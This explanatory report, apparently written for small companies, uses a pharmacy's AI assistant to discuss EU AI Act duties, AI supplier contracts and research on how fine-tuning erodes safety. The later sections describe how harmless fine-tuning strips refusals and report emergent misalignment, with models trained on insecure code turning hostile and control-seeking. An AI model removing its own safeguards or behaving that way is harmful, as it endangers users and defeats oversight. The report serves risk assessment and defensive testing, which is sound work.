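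### The pharmacy begins to triage emergency patients

If the pharmacy opens an emergency line where the assistant questions people with sudden symptoms and decides whom a doctor should call back first, the system becomes high-risk, even though the model's weights are unchanged. Annex III of the Act lists emergency healthcare patient triage as a high-risk use.

The Act exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk rules if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Triage is unlikely to qualify, since a wrong ranking could kill someone. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. A provider that uses the exemption must still document its reasons.

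The duties in this table come mainly from the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The last column adapts Schnurr's proposals for what suppliers might share.

| Duty | What the pharmacy has to do | What it could ask suppliers for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks and misuse, test before launch, and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable | Risks they found, their countermeasures, the scope of their tests |
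| Data | Use training and test data that represent the people it will serve | Types of data, quality checks, known gaps, results of bias tests |
| Accuracy and robustness | State the system's accuracy and protect it against attacks | Performance across different inputs, causes of deterioration, vulnerabilities |
| Logs | Record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | Logs from components that run on the suppliers' computers |
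| Monitoring and incidents | Follow the system in use and report serious incidents | Updates, patches, and incidents in other systems with the same component |

Article 9 would change the pharmacy's testing most, because it requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The pharmacy would have to decide beforehand what share of heart attacks the assistant may rank too low, and then measure that share. A developer's refusal rate can't supply that figure, because the danger in triage is that the assistant gives a wrong ranking in response to an innocent message.

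The 20,000 support transcripts also become a problem, because the Act requires data that suit the setting and the people concerned, and customers asking about late parcels don't represent people with chest pain. The pharmacy would need new examples, and probably doctors to check them.

It would also have to let a competent person override or stop the assistant, run a quality management system, prepare technical documentation and keep it for ten years, register the system, and put the EU's CE marking on it. Because it also operates the system, it must tell patients that it is using the system. Small companies may use a simplified documentation form and scale their quality management to their size, but they must provide the same level of protection.

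Because the pharmacy runs the model on servers it rents, it can get at the logs more easily. Schnurr observes that a company using an API often can't see what the developer's computers recorded, and the Act requires the company to keep only the logs under its control. The developer is the harder supplier to deal with. Article 25(4) calls for a written agreement even though the model is open-source, but the developer may never have heard of the pharmacy and has little reason to negotiate with one of perhaps a hundred thousand people who downloaded the files.

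### Dates and missing guidance

The amended wording of Article 25 entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The same amendment postponed the application of the high-risk rules, including Article 25, so in December 2026 a company can cite the article in a negotiation but can't yet enforce it.

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for general models released from then on |
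| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for general models released earlier |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under existing safety laws, such as medical devices |

Triage software may well be a medical device, which would put it in both of the last two rows. Under the amendment, such a system goes through the approval procedure for medical devices, but a cautious pharmacy would plan for the earlier date. A system lawfully on the market before the date that applies to it can stay there without meeting the new rules until its design changes significantly. The pharmacy could therefore launch a triage assistant in November 2027 and avoid most of the duties for a while. It would still be responsible for any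 harm, and replacing the model might end the grace period.

Companies preparing to comply have little guidance. They would be presumed compliant if they followed harmonised standards, but the European bodies that write these standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the bodies have since published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and are still working on the rest.

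*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines that the Commission plans to issue, including some on what counts as a substantial modification and some on responsibilities along the value chain, the series of companies that contribute to a system. No public draft of the value-chain guidelines appears to exist as of early December 2026. The draft that the Commission put out for comment in the summer is a separate document on which systems are high-risk. Article 25 also allows the AI Office to publish free model terms for the written agreements, but doesn't require it to.

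### CERRE's proposals for passing information along the chain

Schnurr wrote his paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, in June 2026, shortly before the EU adopted the amendment. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the project or gave input, although the views are Schnurr's own.

Schnurr compares two ways of getting information to the provider of a high-risk system. The provider could make a separate agreement with every supplier, which is how Article 25(4) reads at first sight. Or each company could ask the one directly before it in the chain. If the pharmacy had obtained its model through a cloud host's catalogue, it would ask the host, and the host would ask the developer. Schnurr prefers the second way because a provider can't sign an agreement with a supplier it doesn't know about, and because it uses contracts that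 already exist.

The weakness is that the host has no duty under Article 25(4) to pass on the pharmacy's questions, and the developer has no duty to answer the host. Schnurr acknowledges that the article barely covers these earlier links in the supply chain and asks for guidance. Details can also get lost. For example, a developer's finding that the model refuses less reliably in long conversations might reach the pharmacy as a general warning about accuracy.

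His most contentious proposal would limit Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. He worries that the duties would otherwise extend to web services that don't know a high-risk system is using them. For example, an assistant might consult a search engine while answering a patient, and nobody could expect the search company to sign an agreement for that.

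For the pharmacy, however, the same limit would remove the developer's duty, because downloading files under a public licence doesn't amount to a contract about an emergency line. The legislators deliberately kept open-source general models within Article 25(4), and Schnurr's reading would give that provision little effect for models that companies simply download. The adopted amendment doesn't contain his limit, though the Commission could still include a similar one in its guidelines.

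Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, as earlier providers already can. He sensibly adds that the exclusion shouldn't protect a supplier that has a contract concerning the high-risk system and knowingly accepted that use. A guardrail vendor that advertised its classifier to hospitals then couldn't rely on a clause forbidding medical use.

He proposes that a provider should tie each request to a specific duty under the Act. A request for all of a supplier's safety tests would fail, but a request for how detection changes with message length, which the provider needs for Article 15, would probably succeed. This protects a small supplier with hundreds of customers from having to answer too many questionnaires. But the provider has to know enough to ask the right question, which is hard when it doesn't know what the supplier has found.

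Schnurr proposes combining requests with notices that suppliers send unprompted, for example when they change a component or discover a vulnerability. Depending on how sensitive the information is, suppliers would publish general descriptions, share test results under confidentiality agreements, or show material only to an authority or a trusted third party. A third party would suit a list of attacks that defeat a classifier, because it could confirm that the vendor had tested against them without giving every customer the list. Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for disclosure through a third party, so the parties would have to write it into their contract. Reporting to an authority instead of the provider would depart further from the current wording, which makes the provider the recipient.

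The paper also recommends that agreements state what happens if a supplier can't or won't provide the information. The pharmacy could ask for the right to run its own tests or end the contract in that case. Schnurr concedes that a small company may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, and that voluntary cooperation may fail just after a serious incident, when the provider needs it most.

### Where the testing duties should lie

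These proposals assume that the downstream company has the main duty to show that a high-risk system is safe. Williams and colleagues question how far lawmakers should rely on regulating downstream companies. These companies are numerous and varied, and their number is growing fast, so supervising them would be difficult and might discourage useful products. Williams and colleagues prefer to start by making developers reduce the risks from later modifications, for instance by restricting which changes customers can make. They would add direct duties for downstream companies where these can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

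That approach suits a developer that offers fine-tuning on its own computers, but it works badly when the developer publishes the model's weights. A developer using it still can't know which patients will call the pharmacy's emergency line. McDermid and colleagues argue that, for hazards in general, someone has to examine the product in its setting, and the argument for downstream duties is the same.

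Economic theory gives a reason not to regulate only the model developer or only the company that adapts the model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that chooses how much to invest in safety and performance, and a specialist company that then adapts the product and shares the revenue. In this model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than having no standard.

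An invented example shows how this can happen. Without regulation, the developer contributes 6 units of safety and the specialist adds 4, for a total of 10. If the developer cut its share to 3, the specialist would still add only 4, and both would earn less from a product with 7 units. But if a law requires the specialist to bring the total to 8, the developer can cut its share to 3, knowing that the specialist must add 5. The product meets the legal standard, but its safety has fallen from 10 to 8. In the model, suitable standards for both companies can prevent this and even leave both better off, because each can count on the other's effort.

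The result points to a risk in the incentives, but it does not predict the AI Act's effects, because the harm in the model comes from weak requirements and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are demanding. A real developer sells to thousands of customers, most of them outside the high-risk categories, and is unlikely to cut its safety work because one pharmacy has to do more. The effect is more plausible for a guardrail vendor whose customers are mainly hospitals. If the hospitals must test everything again anyway, the vendor can save money by testing less, unless the written agreement requires it to show the hospitals its tests.

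## What supplier contracts promise and exclude

Where the high-risk rules don't apply, a downstream company's contracts determine most of what it can demand from its suppliers. The large suppliers' standard terms, which a company accepts when it opens an account, contain almost no promises about safety. They mainly set out who pays when something goes wrong, and the downstream company usually pays for an unsafe answer.

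The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the services agreement OpenAI used from May 2025, and Google Cloud's terms for its AI services. A newer OpenAI agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such changes, so a company signing now has to check each clause against the current wording. To indemnify someone is to cover the cost of a claim that a third party brings against them.

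| | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 | Google Cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warranty | None about the model | The service materially matches its documentation | None for preview features; warns that AI output may be inaccurate or offensive |
| Liability cap | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months | Set in the main agreement; at most $25,000 for preview features |
| Supplier indemnifies customer for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
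| Customer indemnifies supplier for | Claims related to inputs, or to uses that break certain rules | Claims related to the customer's application or content, or to uses that break the agreement | Set in the main agreement |
| Notice of model changes | No clause | Only if an update materially reduces functionality | None for preview features; the main agreement covers discontinued services |
| Customer's own duties | Judge whether outputs suit its use, and warn users to check facts | Evaluate whether outputs are accurate and appropriate | Take sole responsibility for how it uses safety filters and for what its AI agents do |

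### Warranties

A warranty is a promise about a product's qualities, and the buyer can claim compensation if the promise is false. Anthropic supplies its service "as is", so the customer accepts any faults. The contract also has a clause making it the parties' entire understanding, and it doesn't list system cards among its documents. The 99.30% score that Anthropic published for messages about suicide and self-harm is useful evidence, but the pharmacy probably couldn't enforce it. If the true figure were 90%, the pharmacy would have difficulty claiming breach of contract, though it might have a claim if Anthropic knew the published figure was false.

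The warranty in OpenAI's 2025 agreement helps only if the documentation describes how safely the model behaves. If the documentation only explains how to send requests to the model, the warranty doesn't cover how often the model refuses them. A buyer with some bargaining power could make such a warranty much more useful by having a test report attached to the contract as part of the documentation.

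Cloud hosts promise that their computers will work. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out several developers' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) covers uptime, so a model that gives dangerous answers can still meet it. AWS makes customers and their users responsible for all decisions and actions based on its AI services. Anthropic's terms still apply to a company that rents an Anthropic model through Bedrock, because AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* repeats them.

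The pharmacy is no better off with its downloaded model, because open-source licences usually disclaim all warranties and liability. If the pharmacy ran the model through Google's AI services, Google Cloud would not accept liability for it either, because its terms exclude liability for open models in its catalogue and models that customers bring themselves.

Suppliers offered even less in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) examined the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, was testing the argument that regulating downstream companies would be enough because they would demand guarantees from developers. All five developers supplied their services "as is" and disclaimed every warranty. Anthropic's business customers also had to indemnify it against practically any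 claim related to their access to its models, even if they had followed the rules.

Anthropic has since narrowed that clause. In late 2023 it also joined OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others in protecting customers against copyright claims, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. The institute's main finding still largely holds, because none of these companies promises in the newer clauses that its models will behave safely.

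### What the caps and indemnities mean after an injury

Suppose the pharmacy pays $60,000 a year for a hosted model. A customer takes a dangerous dose on the assistant's advice, sues the pharmacy and wins $2 million. Under either Anthropic's cap or OpenAI's 2025 cap, the pharmacy could normally recover at most $60,000 from the supplier, and only if it could show that the supplier was at fault. It might recover nothing, because both contracts exclude indirect losses, and the supplier would argue that a payment to an injured third party is an indirect loss. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* lists such a clause for 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks, including OpenAI.

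The pharmacy's customer might sue OpenAI instead. The 2025 agreement required OpenAI's customers to indemnify it against claims related to their applications, and the cap didn't apply to indemnities. On a plain reading, the pharmacy would owe OpenAI the full $2 million plus legal fees.

Anthropic's indemnity clause covers claims "related to" what the customer or its users type into the model. An answer about a dose is related to the question that prompted it, so Anthropic could argue that the pharmacy must pay for a claim about that answer, though the clause may be aimed at people who enter stolen or unlawful material. The pharmacy would not have to pay to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract. The indemnity has no cap either. A pharmacy with a lawyer should ask for a sentence limiting the clause to unlawful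 inputs.

The law may override some of these limits. Anthropic's cap applies only as far as the law permits, and some countries don't let a company limit its liability for death or injury caused by negligence. Google's liability cap for preview features doesn't override any exception for such cases in the main agreement. Whether a limit holds can therefore depend on which law governs the contract. Anthropic's contract uses Irish law for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and Californian law for everyone else.

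### Why a copyright indemnity doesn't cover an unsafe answer

Anthropic's indemnity covers only claims that the use of its service or the outputs violated someone's intellectual property rights. If a publisher claimed that a pharmacy's assistant had copied its medical handbook, Anthropic might have to defend the pharmacy and pay the damages. The indemnity would not cover a claim from a customer who took too many tablets and said the assistant's answer injured her, however bad the answer was.

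Suppliers have a commercial reason to treat copyright claims and the risk of injury differently. Copyright claims often concern the training data, which the developer chose. The risk of injury depends heavily on how a customer uses the model, and the developer can't easily set one price for both selling medicines and writing slogans. That reasoning is weaker when the fault lies in the model itself, for example if it handles long conversations about self-harm badly in every product built on it.

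The copyright indemnity can also affect a company's choice of safety filter. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers lose it if they disable or don't use relevant filtering or safety features that OpenAI provides, or if they combine the output with another company's products. Google Cloud has a similar exception for customers who disable or modify its filters. A pharmacy that replaced the supplier's filter with a specialist vendor's could lose its protection against copyright claims, even if the new filter caught more of the dangerous messages. The pharmacy should ask the supplier before switching anything off.

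### Medical uses that suppliers exclude

Google Cloud forbids customers to use its generative AI services for clinical purposes or as a substitute for professional medical advice. It also forbids using them in any service that people under 18 are likely to use, which could well include a pharmacy's website. OpenAI says its services are not intended to diagnose or treat any health condition, and makes the customer responsible for complying with medical law.

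An assistant that tracks parcels is well within these limits. One that tells a customer whether two medicines are safe together comes close to them, and one that ranks emergency patients breaks Google's. Under the EU AI Act, a supplier can avoid its duty to help by excluding high-risk uses, and Google's restriction might count as such an exclusion. The pharmacy has to compare each planned function with these clauses before it builds anything, because an injured customer's lawyer could point out that the supplier had warned against that use.

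### Permission to test

A company that wants to know how a hosted model or classifier fails has to attack it, and the contract may forbid that. OpenAI's 2025 agreement prohibited customers from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". The clause was presumably meant for people who misuse the service, but adversarial testers also try to bypass safeguards. A customer that broke the rule could be suspended, and it lost its protection against claims for indirect losses. A supplier's automated monitoring may be unable to distinguish a pharmacy sending 5,000 disguised requests for sleeping pills as a test from an attacker sending the same requests.

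Google Cloud lets customers run benchmark tests themselves but not have a third party run them. A pharmacy with one programmer would probably want to hire a testing firm. The terms don't specify whether a search for harmful answers counts as a benchmark, or whether a test of the pharmacy's finished assistant counts as a test of Google's service. Customers may publish results only if they include everything needed to repeat the test and let Google test the customers' public products in return. Google forbids customers to publish any performance tests of two security products, an intrusion detection system and one edition of its firewall. Like a guardrail classifier's, the value of these products depends on what they catch.

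Anthropic's main terms neither permit nor forbid adversarial testing. They ban reverse engineering and incorporate a separate usage policy, so a customer has to read both documents.

A vendor that wants to keep successful attacks from spreading only needs to forbid customers to publish them. If it banned the testing itself, customers would have to trust the vendor's detection rate without checking it.

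### Guardrail vendors

A buyer should look for the detection rate in the product contract, because a rate that appears only on a vendor's website may have no more legal weight than the rest of the site. For example, Lakera, which sells a guardrail classifier, does not warrant in its website terms that the site's information is complete or accurate, and it limits its liability under those terms to 1,000 Swiss francs a year. Its product has a separate contract. The pharmacy should ask the vendor to include the detection rate in the product contract, along with the test set, the languages and the date.

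Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024), the testing firm's standard agreement for its security services, takes effect when a customer creates an account or first uses the service. A programmer who signs up to try a product could bind their company to the agreement before anyone has read the clauses on liability or testing.

Some model suppliers provide their own filters. Google Cloud makes the customer solely responsible for using, not using or modifying its filters, so a pharmacy that keeps the default settings is responsible for that choice too.

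A liability cap based on fees gives even less protection with a classifier than with a model, because the classifier usually costs less. If the pharmacy paid its vendor $500 a month, a cap of one year's fees would be $6,000, but the injuries it bought the classifier to prevent could cost millions.

### Clauses worth negotiating

A large buyer can ask for different terms. A small buyer will probably have to accept the standard contract, but it can get part of the benefit of those terms in other ways.

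| Clause | What to ask for | What a small buyer can do instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed version | The supplier keeps the tested version available for a stated period | Keep a copy of downloaded weights, or record the version that produced each answer |
| Notice | Warning before any change to the model or its filters, and prompt news of discovered failures | Send the same test questions every day and investigate when the answers change |
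| Test reports | Full results under a confidentiality agreement | Save dated copies of published results and send the supplier written questions |
| Permission to test | A right to run adversarial tests, including through a contractor | Choose a classifier that it can download and test on its own machines |
| Incident help | A named contact, a response time and access to logs | Keep its own logs and build a switch that turns the assistant off |
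| Share of liability | A higher cap for injuries caused by the supplier's component | Buy insurance, and pass questions about doses to a pharmacist |

Notice is probably the most useful of these, and the standard clauses cover it poorly. OpenAI's 2025 agreement required notice only when an update materially reduced the service's functionality. Loosening a filter would arguably increase functionality, because the model would answer more questions, but it would also expose the pharmacy to more dangerous answers. A customer relying on such a clause might never have heard that Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%. A better clause would require notice of any change that could affect refusals or detection in either direction, early enough for the customer to repeat its tests.

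A pharmacy that stays on a fixed version of a model also keeps that version's known faults. The contract should let the customer choose when to switch and require the supplier to report serious faults in the old version until then. Google Cloud's preview products are a poor choice because the company may change them without notice, and its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* normally forbid commercial use.

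Some of the substitutes take almost no effort. *Lakera Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's software documentation, describes a setting, off by default, that makes Lakera's classifier return its model version with each response. If the pharmacy turned this setting on and logged the version, it would notice an update the same day and could later show which version had missed a message.

An email from a supplier's support desk permitting a test is also worth keeping, although it may not change the contract. Anthropic, for example, accepts individual amendments only if they are in writing and signed by both sides. The email would still show that the pharmacy had asked permission and tested in good faith.

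### Injured people and insurance

All these clauses divide losses between the companies that agreed to them. If a customer's child swallows tablets that the assistant wrongly described as harmless, the $60,000 cap doesn't limit what the child can claim from the pharmacy or the supplier, because the child never agreed to it. The cap limits only what one company can recover from the other. Product liability and negligence law determine which claims an injured person can bring.

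Companies pass some terms on to their own customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software contracts that bind the seller's customers to Anthropic's terms and repeat its warning that factual statements may be false. Anthropic requires its customers to give users that warning, so a pharmacy that builds an assistant on its model would have to tell people to check what the assistant says about their medicines. The warning may prevent some injuries, but it's odd to attach it to a service that people use to find out whether a medicine is safe.

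Insurance can cover part of what the suppliers won't, unless the policy excludes the same harm. The pharmacy should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers bodily injury caused by an AI system's answer. A general liability policy may exclude AI, a cyber policy may cover stolen data but not injuries, and a professional liability policy may cover only a pharmacist's advice.

The pharmacy should separately ask its insurer whether its policy covers the indemnities. Liability policies often exclude obligations that a company took on only by contract, and a promise to pay a model supplier's damages and legal fees could fall under that exclusion. The pharmacy should show the insurer its supplier contracts before signing them, while it can still change the contract, the policy or the product.

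## How fine-tuning and other changes affect the developer's test results

Standard contracts make the downstream company responsible for the consequences of its own changes. Fine-tuning is the change most likely to invalidate the developer's refusal tests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on two public datasets of ordinary questions and answers. Nothing in the data encouraged harm, but both models gave more harmful answers afterwards, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues recount in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025).

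Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples can remove most of a model's refusals, and it takes far less computation than the EU's threshold for treating a company as a new provider. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, began with models that complied with almost none of the harmful requests on a standard list. After training on 100 harmless examples, the worst-affected model complied with 85.7% of them. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so a company that checked only the quality of its model's answers could easily miss the loss of refusals. The researchers had themselves trained the refusals into the model they analysed most closely, and a large developer's refusals may be harder to remove.

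*HyperSafe* (2026) reports smaller but still serious losses. Training ordinary adapters raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%, depending on the test. If the pharmacy's model reached those rates, then before the classifier caught any, it would give harmful answers to 190 to 310 of its 1,000 harmful requests a month, instead of the 20 that the model card implies.

### Why refusals weaken

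Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning can undo safety training. One explanation is that particular training examples push the weights in a direction that reverses it. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the examples that conflicted most with safety, on those that conflicted least, and on a random selection. Refusals collapsed to a similar degree each time, so conflicting examples can't be the whole explanation.

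Another explanation for the loss is forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) takes this view and borrows remedies from research on models that learn one task after another. An experiment by Fraser and colleagues partly supports it. They had a small Llama model answer the training questions itself, then trained it on its own answers. It ended up much less harmful than a model trained on human-written answers to the same questions, which suggests that most of the loss of safety comes from training on unfamiliar answers. The pharmacy's transcripts are unfamiliar in this sense because its own support staff wrote them.

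Guo and colleagues argue that the model still recognises a harmful request but no longer acts on it. A language model processes text in layers, and researchers can estimate after each layer which words it is about to produce. They calculated

margin = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word

When the margin between the refusal score and the compliance score is positive, the model is leaning towards a refusal. In the original model, the margin became positive near the last layer. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose from layer to layer, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher, so the margin stayed negative. Refusals also became 11.2 times as sensitive to small weight changes in the last layer, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions. The best evidence for this account is that refusals were easy to restore. A few safety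 examples brought them back, and starting the model's reply with the opening words of a refusal halved the rate of harmful answers without any training.

These explanations can all be partly right. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several more, including the idea that safe models occupy a "safe basin" of weight settings and that fine-tuning can push them out of it. None of these explanations lets a company like the pharmacy predict the loss of safety from reading its training data.

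### Models fine-tuned for medicine

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the measurements closest to the pharmacy's case in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*. They wrote 1,100 dangerous medical requests in ten categories, including deliberate overdoses and lethal drug interactions. About 40% of the requests had a professional or forensic pretext. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the requests. One medical model built on Llama gave unsafe answers to 4.8%, and another, UltraMedical, to 61.2%. An AI judge graded the answers and agreed with human reviewers 91% of the time on a sample of 200. Judging errors therefore can't explain UltraMedical's much higher rate, though they could explain much of the difference between 1.6% and 4.8%.

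UltraMedical did much better in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which concerns models that control care robots. It was consistently safer than its base model, while three other medical families were less safe. One of the three was Aloe. Li and colleagues present an Aloe model as a success because its rate of unsafe answers fell from 59.7% to 23.9%, but they compared it with the raw Llama model, which had no training in following instructions or refusing. The Aloe model's rate is poor compared with the 1.6% for Meta's finished chat model. A vendor that says its medical model is "safer than the base" should therefore specify whether it means the raw model or the chat model.

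Comparisons between models that differ only in their medical training mostly suggest that this training reduces safety. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests conversations in Japanese, medical training lowered a Qwen model's safety score from 5.60 to 4.50, and a larger one's from 6.40 to 4.85. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medically trained Qwen model did worse than its base model on every safety measure. It reversed 14 of 28 correct answers when the case description contained a contradiction, a weakness that did not show in its ordinary test scores.

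The results are milder for everyday questions. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, compared three medical models with three general ones on 200 real patient questions. Three AI judges rated how much harm each answer could do if the patient acted on it, from 0 to 5, and the six models' averages ranged from 1.24 to 1.43. Two of the medical models mentioned high-risk medicines less but made more overconfident claims. One of them, OpenBioLLM, gave unsafe answers to 61.8% of Li's dangerous requests. The two sets of results are compatible because most patients don't ask for anything dangerous, but the pharmacy has to run both kinds of test.

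### When the measurement is unreliable

Testing a fine-tuned model once may mislead a company, because chance in both the training and the model's answers affects the result. Fraser and colleagues trained two small models on two datasets and repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random details of training. They saved and tested 150 versions, including those trained on the models' own answers. Training on human-written answers always made the models substantially more harmful, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, two Llama models that differed only in their seed fulfilled 73% and 82% of the same 440 unsafe requests. Part of that gap came from chance in the answers, since a model usually words its reply differently each time. If the pharmacy retrains its assistant every month in the same way, it can't assume that the new version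 is as safe as the old one.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, also found problems with the judging. The researchers fine-tuned four models on five datasets and asked them 1,840 harmful questions from four collections. Some models trained on multiple-choice exams replied to harmful questions with a single letter. Llama Guard, a guardrail classifier from Meta used as the judge, labelled many of these letters unsafe. One Qwen model's apparent rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after exam training, but much of what was counted as harmful was nonsense. When the same model was trained on school mathematics instead, its rate fell to 8.5%.

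The choice of questions could also reverse the conclusion. A Llama model trained on mathematics looked safer than the original on one set of questions and less safe on another. Judging whether a model refused gave different results from judging whether its answer was harmful, because a model can answer a bad request harmlessly, with a warning and general information, instead of refusing. The pharmacy should decide which of the two it cares about before it sees any results, and have someone read a sample of the answers.

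Missing answers can make a model look safer than it is. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), one small model scored a fairly low 18.3% on the audit's measure of harmful answering, but the audit recorded answers for only 63.8% of the requests.

The Canadian follow-up also contains the best evidence that fine-tuning can leave safety intact. Safety usually worsened in the first one or two passes through the training data and then recovered. Leaving aside the exam-trained Qwen models, both models with 8 billion parameters, the size of the pharmacy's, ended about as safe as they started. Fraser's models, by contrast, either stayed at the higher level of harm or got worse. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know what causes the recovery, so the pharmacy shouldn't train for longer in the hope of getting it.

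### Models that other people have already fine-tuned

Many companies download a fine-tuned model instead of making their own. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested publicly shared fine-tuned models from two small model families on 15 benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points worse they were than the developer's instruction-trained model, so a negative number is an improvement.

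| Measure | Eight Llama derivatives, average | Four Qwen derivatives, average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing harmful requests | 4.9 | −0.7 |
| Refusing help with cyberattacks | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Accepting harmless requests | −2.6 | 20.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 9.5 | 9.2 |

The averages include models whose makers deliberately weakened safety, and the Llama group includes the raw model from before instruction training. Without the raw model, the group's average loss on harmful requests falls from 4.9 to about 3.1 points. Individually, the remaining Llama derivatives ranged from 14.2 points worse to 6.2 points better.

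This is far from a general collapse of safety, but the Qwen results suggest that a modified model can also refuse more harmless requests. One Qwen derivative became 18.5 points better at refusing harmful requests but 29.7 points worse at accepting harmless ones. A pharmacy that tested only harmful requests would see the improvement but not the additional refusals of harmless requests.

### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

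Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and it can also make a model behave harmfully on tasks unrelated to its training, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

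One explanation is that fine-tuning on bad examples leads the model to imitate the kind of author who would write them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which bad training data from four unrelated fields activated the same component inside the model, one that existed before fine-tuning. Holding this component out during training cut the broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misbehaviour varies across questions and that the model's internal state before fine-tuning partly predicts where it will appear.

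By November 2026, researchers had reproduced the effect in many models and several training methods. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause as contested, because supporters of each explanation used different data and models. The type of misbehaviour depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice recommend harmful things.

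That last result matters to the pharmacy. Its transcripts come from people trying to help, so they are unlikely to cause broad misbehaviour. But if one agent regularly gave wrong advice about doses, the model would learn from hundreds of bad examples. A pharmacist should check the medical replies before training, and should do so even if emergent misalignment didn't exist.

### What it costs to preserve or restore refusals

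The easiest remedy is to mix examples of good refusals into the training data. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few such examples, and Li and colleagues credit the Aloe model's improvement to safety examples in its medical training data. The pharmacy could have a pharmacist write some for the requests it is most concerned about. Training only a small adapter also reduced the early damage in Guo's experiments, but the protection weakened as the training data grew, so it may be weaker with the pharmacy's 20,000 transcripts than with 100 examples.

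Other methods change the weights or add a component. SafeLoRA compares the developer's chat model with the raw model from before safety training and uses the difference to correct an adapter's changes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured the drawbacks of this correction on the larger Llama model.

| Training data and method | Accuracy on the task | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
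| Mathematics, ordinary adapter | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| Mathematics, SafeLoRA set for safety | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| Mathematics, SafeLoRA set for accuracy | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Science, ordinary adapter | 74.1% | 3.6% |
| Science, SafeLoRA set for accuracy | 69.9% | 6.7% |

On mathematics, SafeLoRA's accuracy setting more than halved the harmful answers with almost no loss of accuracy, while its safety setting removed most of what the model had learned from fine-tuning. On science, the accuracy setting made the model both less accurate and more harmful, so a company fine-tuning on science data could not have relied on the mathematics result.

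*HyperSafe* reports better results with an add-on 3% to 4% of the main model's size, which brought harmful answers below 1% on all 12 datasets and kept task accuracy within one percentage point. Han and Takahashi used the developer's original model to make a small patch that anyone can attach to its derivatives without training. The patch improved the Llama derivatives' refusal of harmful requests by about 8.5 points, more than they had lost on average. The trade-offs were sharper for the Qwen models, where safety gains came with worse handling of harmless requests or lower general ability. Any of these remedies changes the model again, so the pharmacy has to test the result.

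### Instructions, documents and tools

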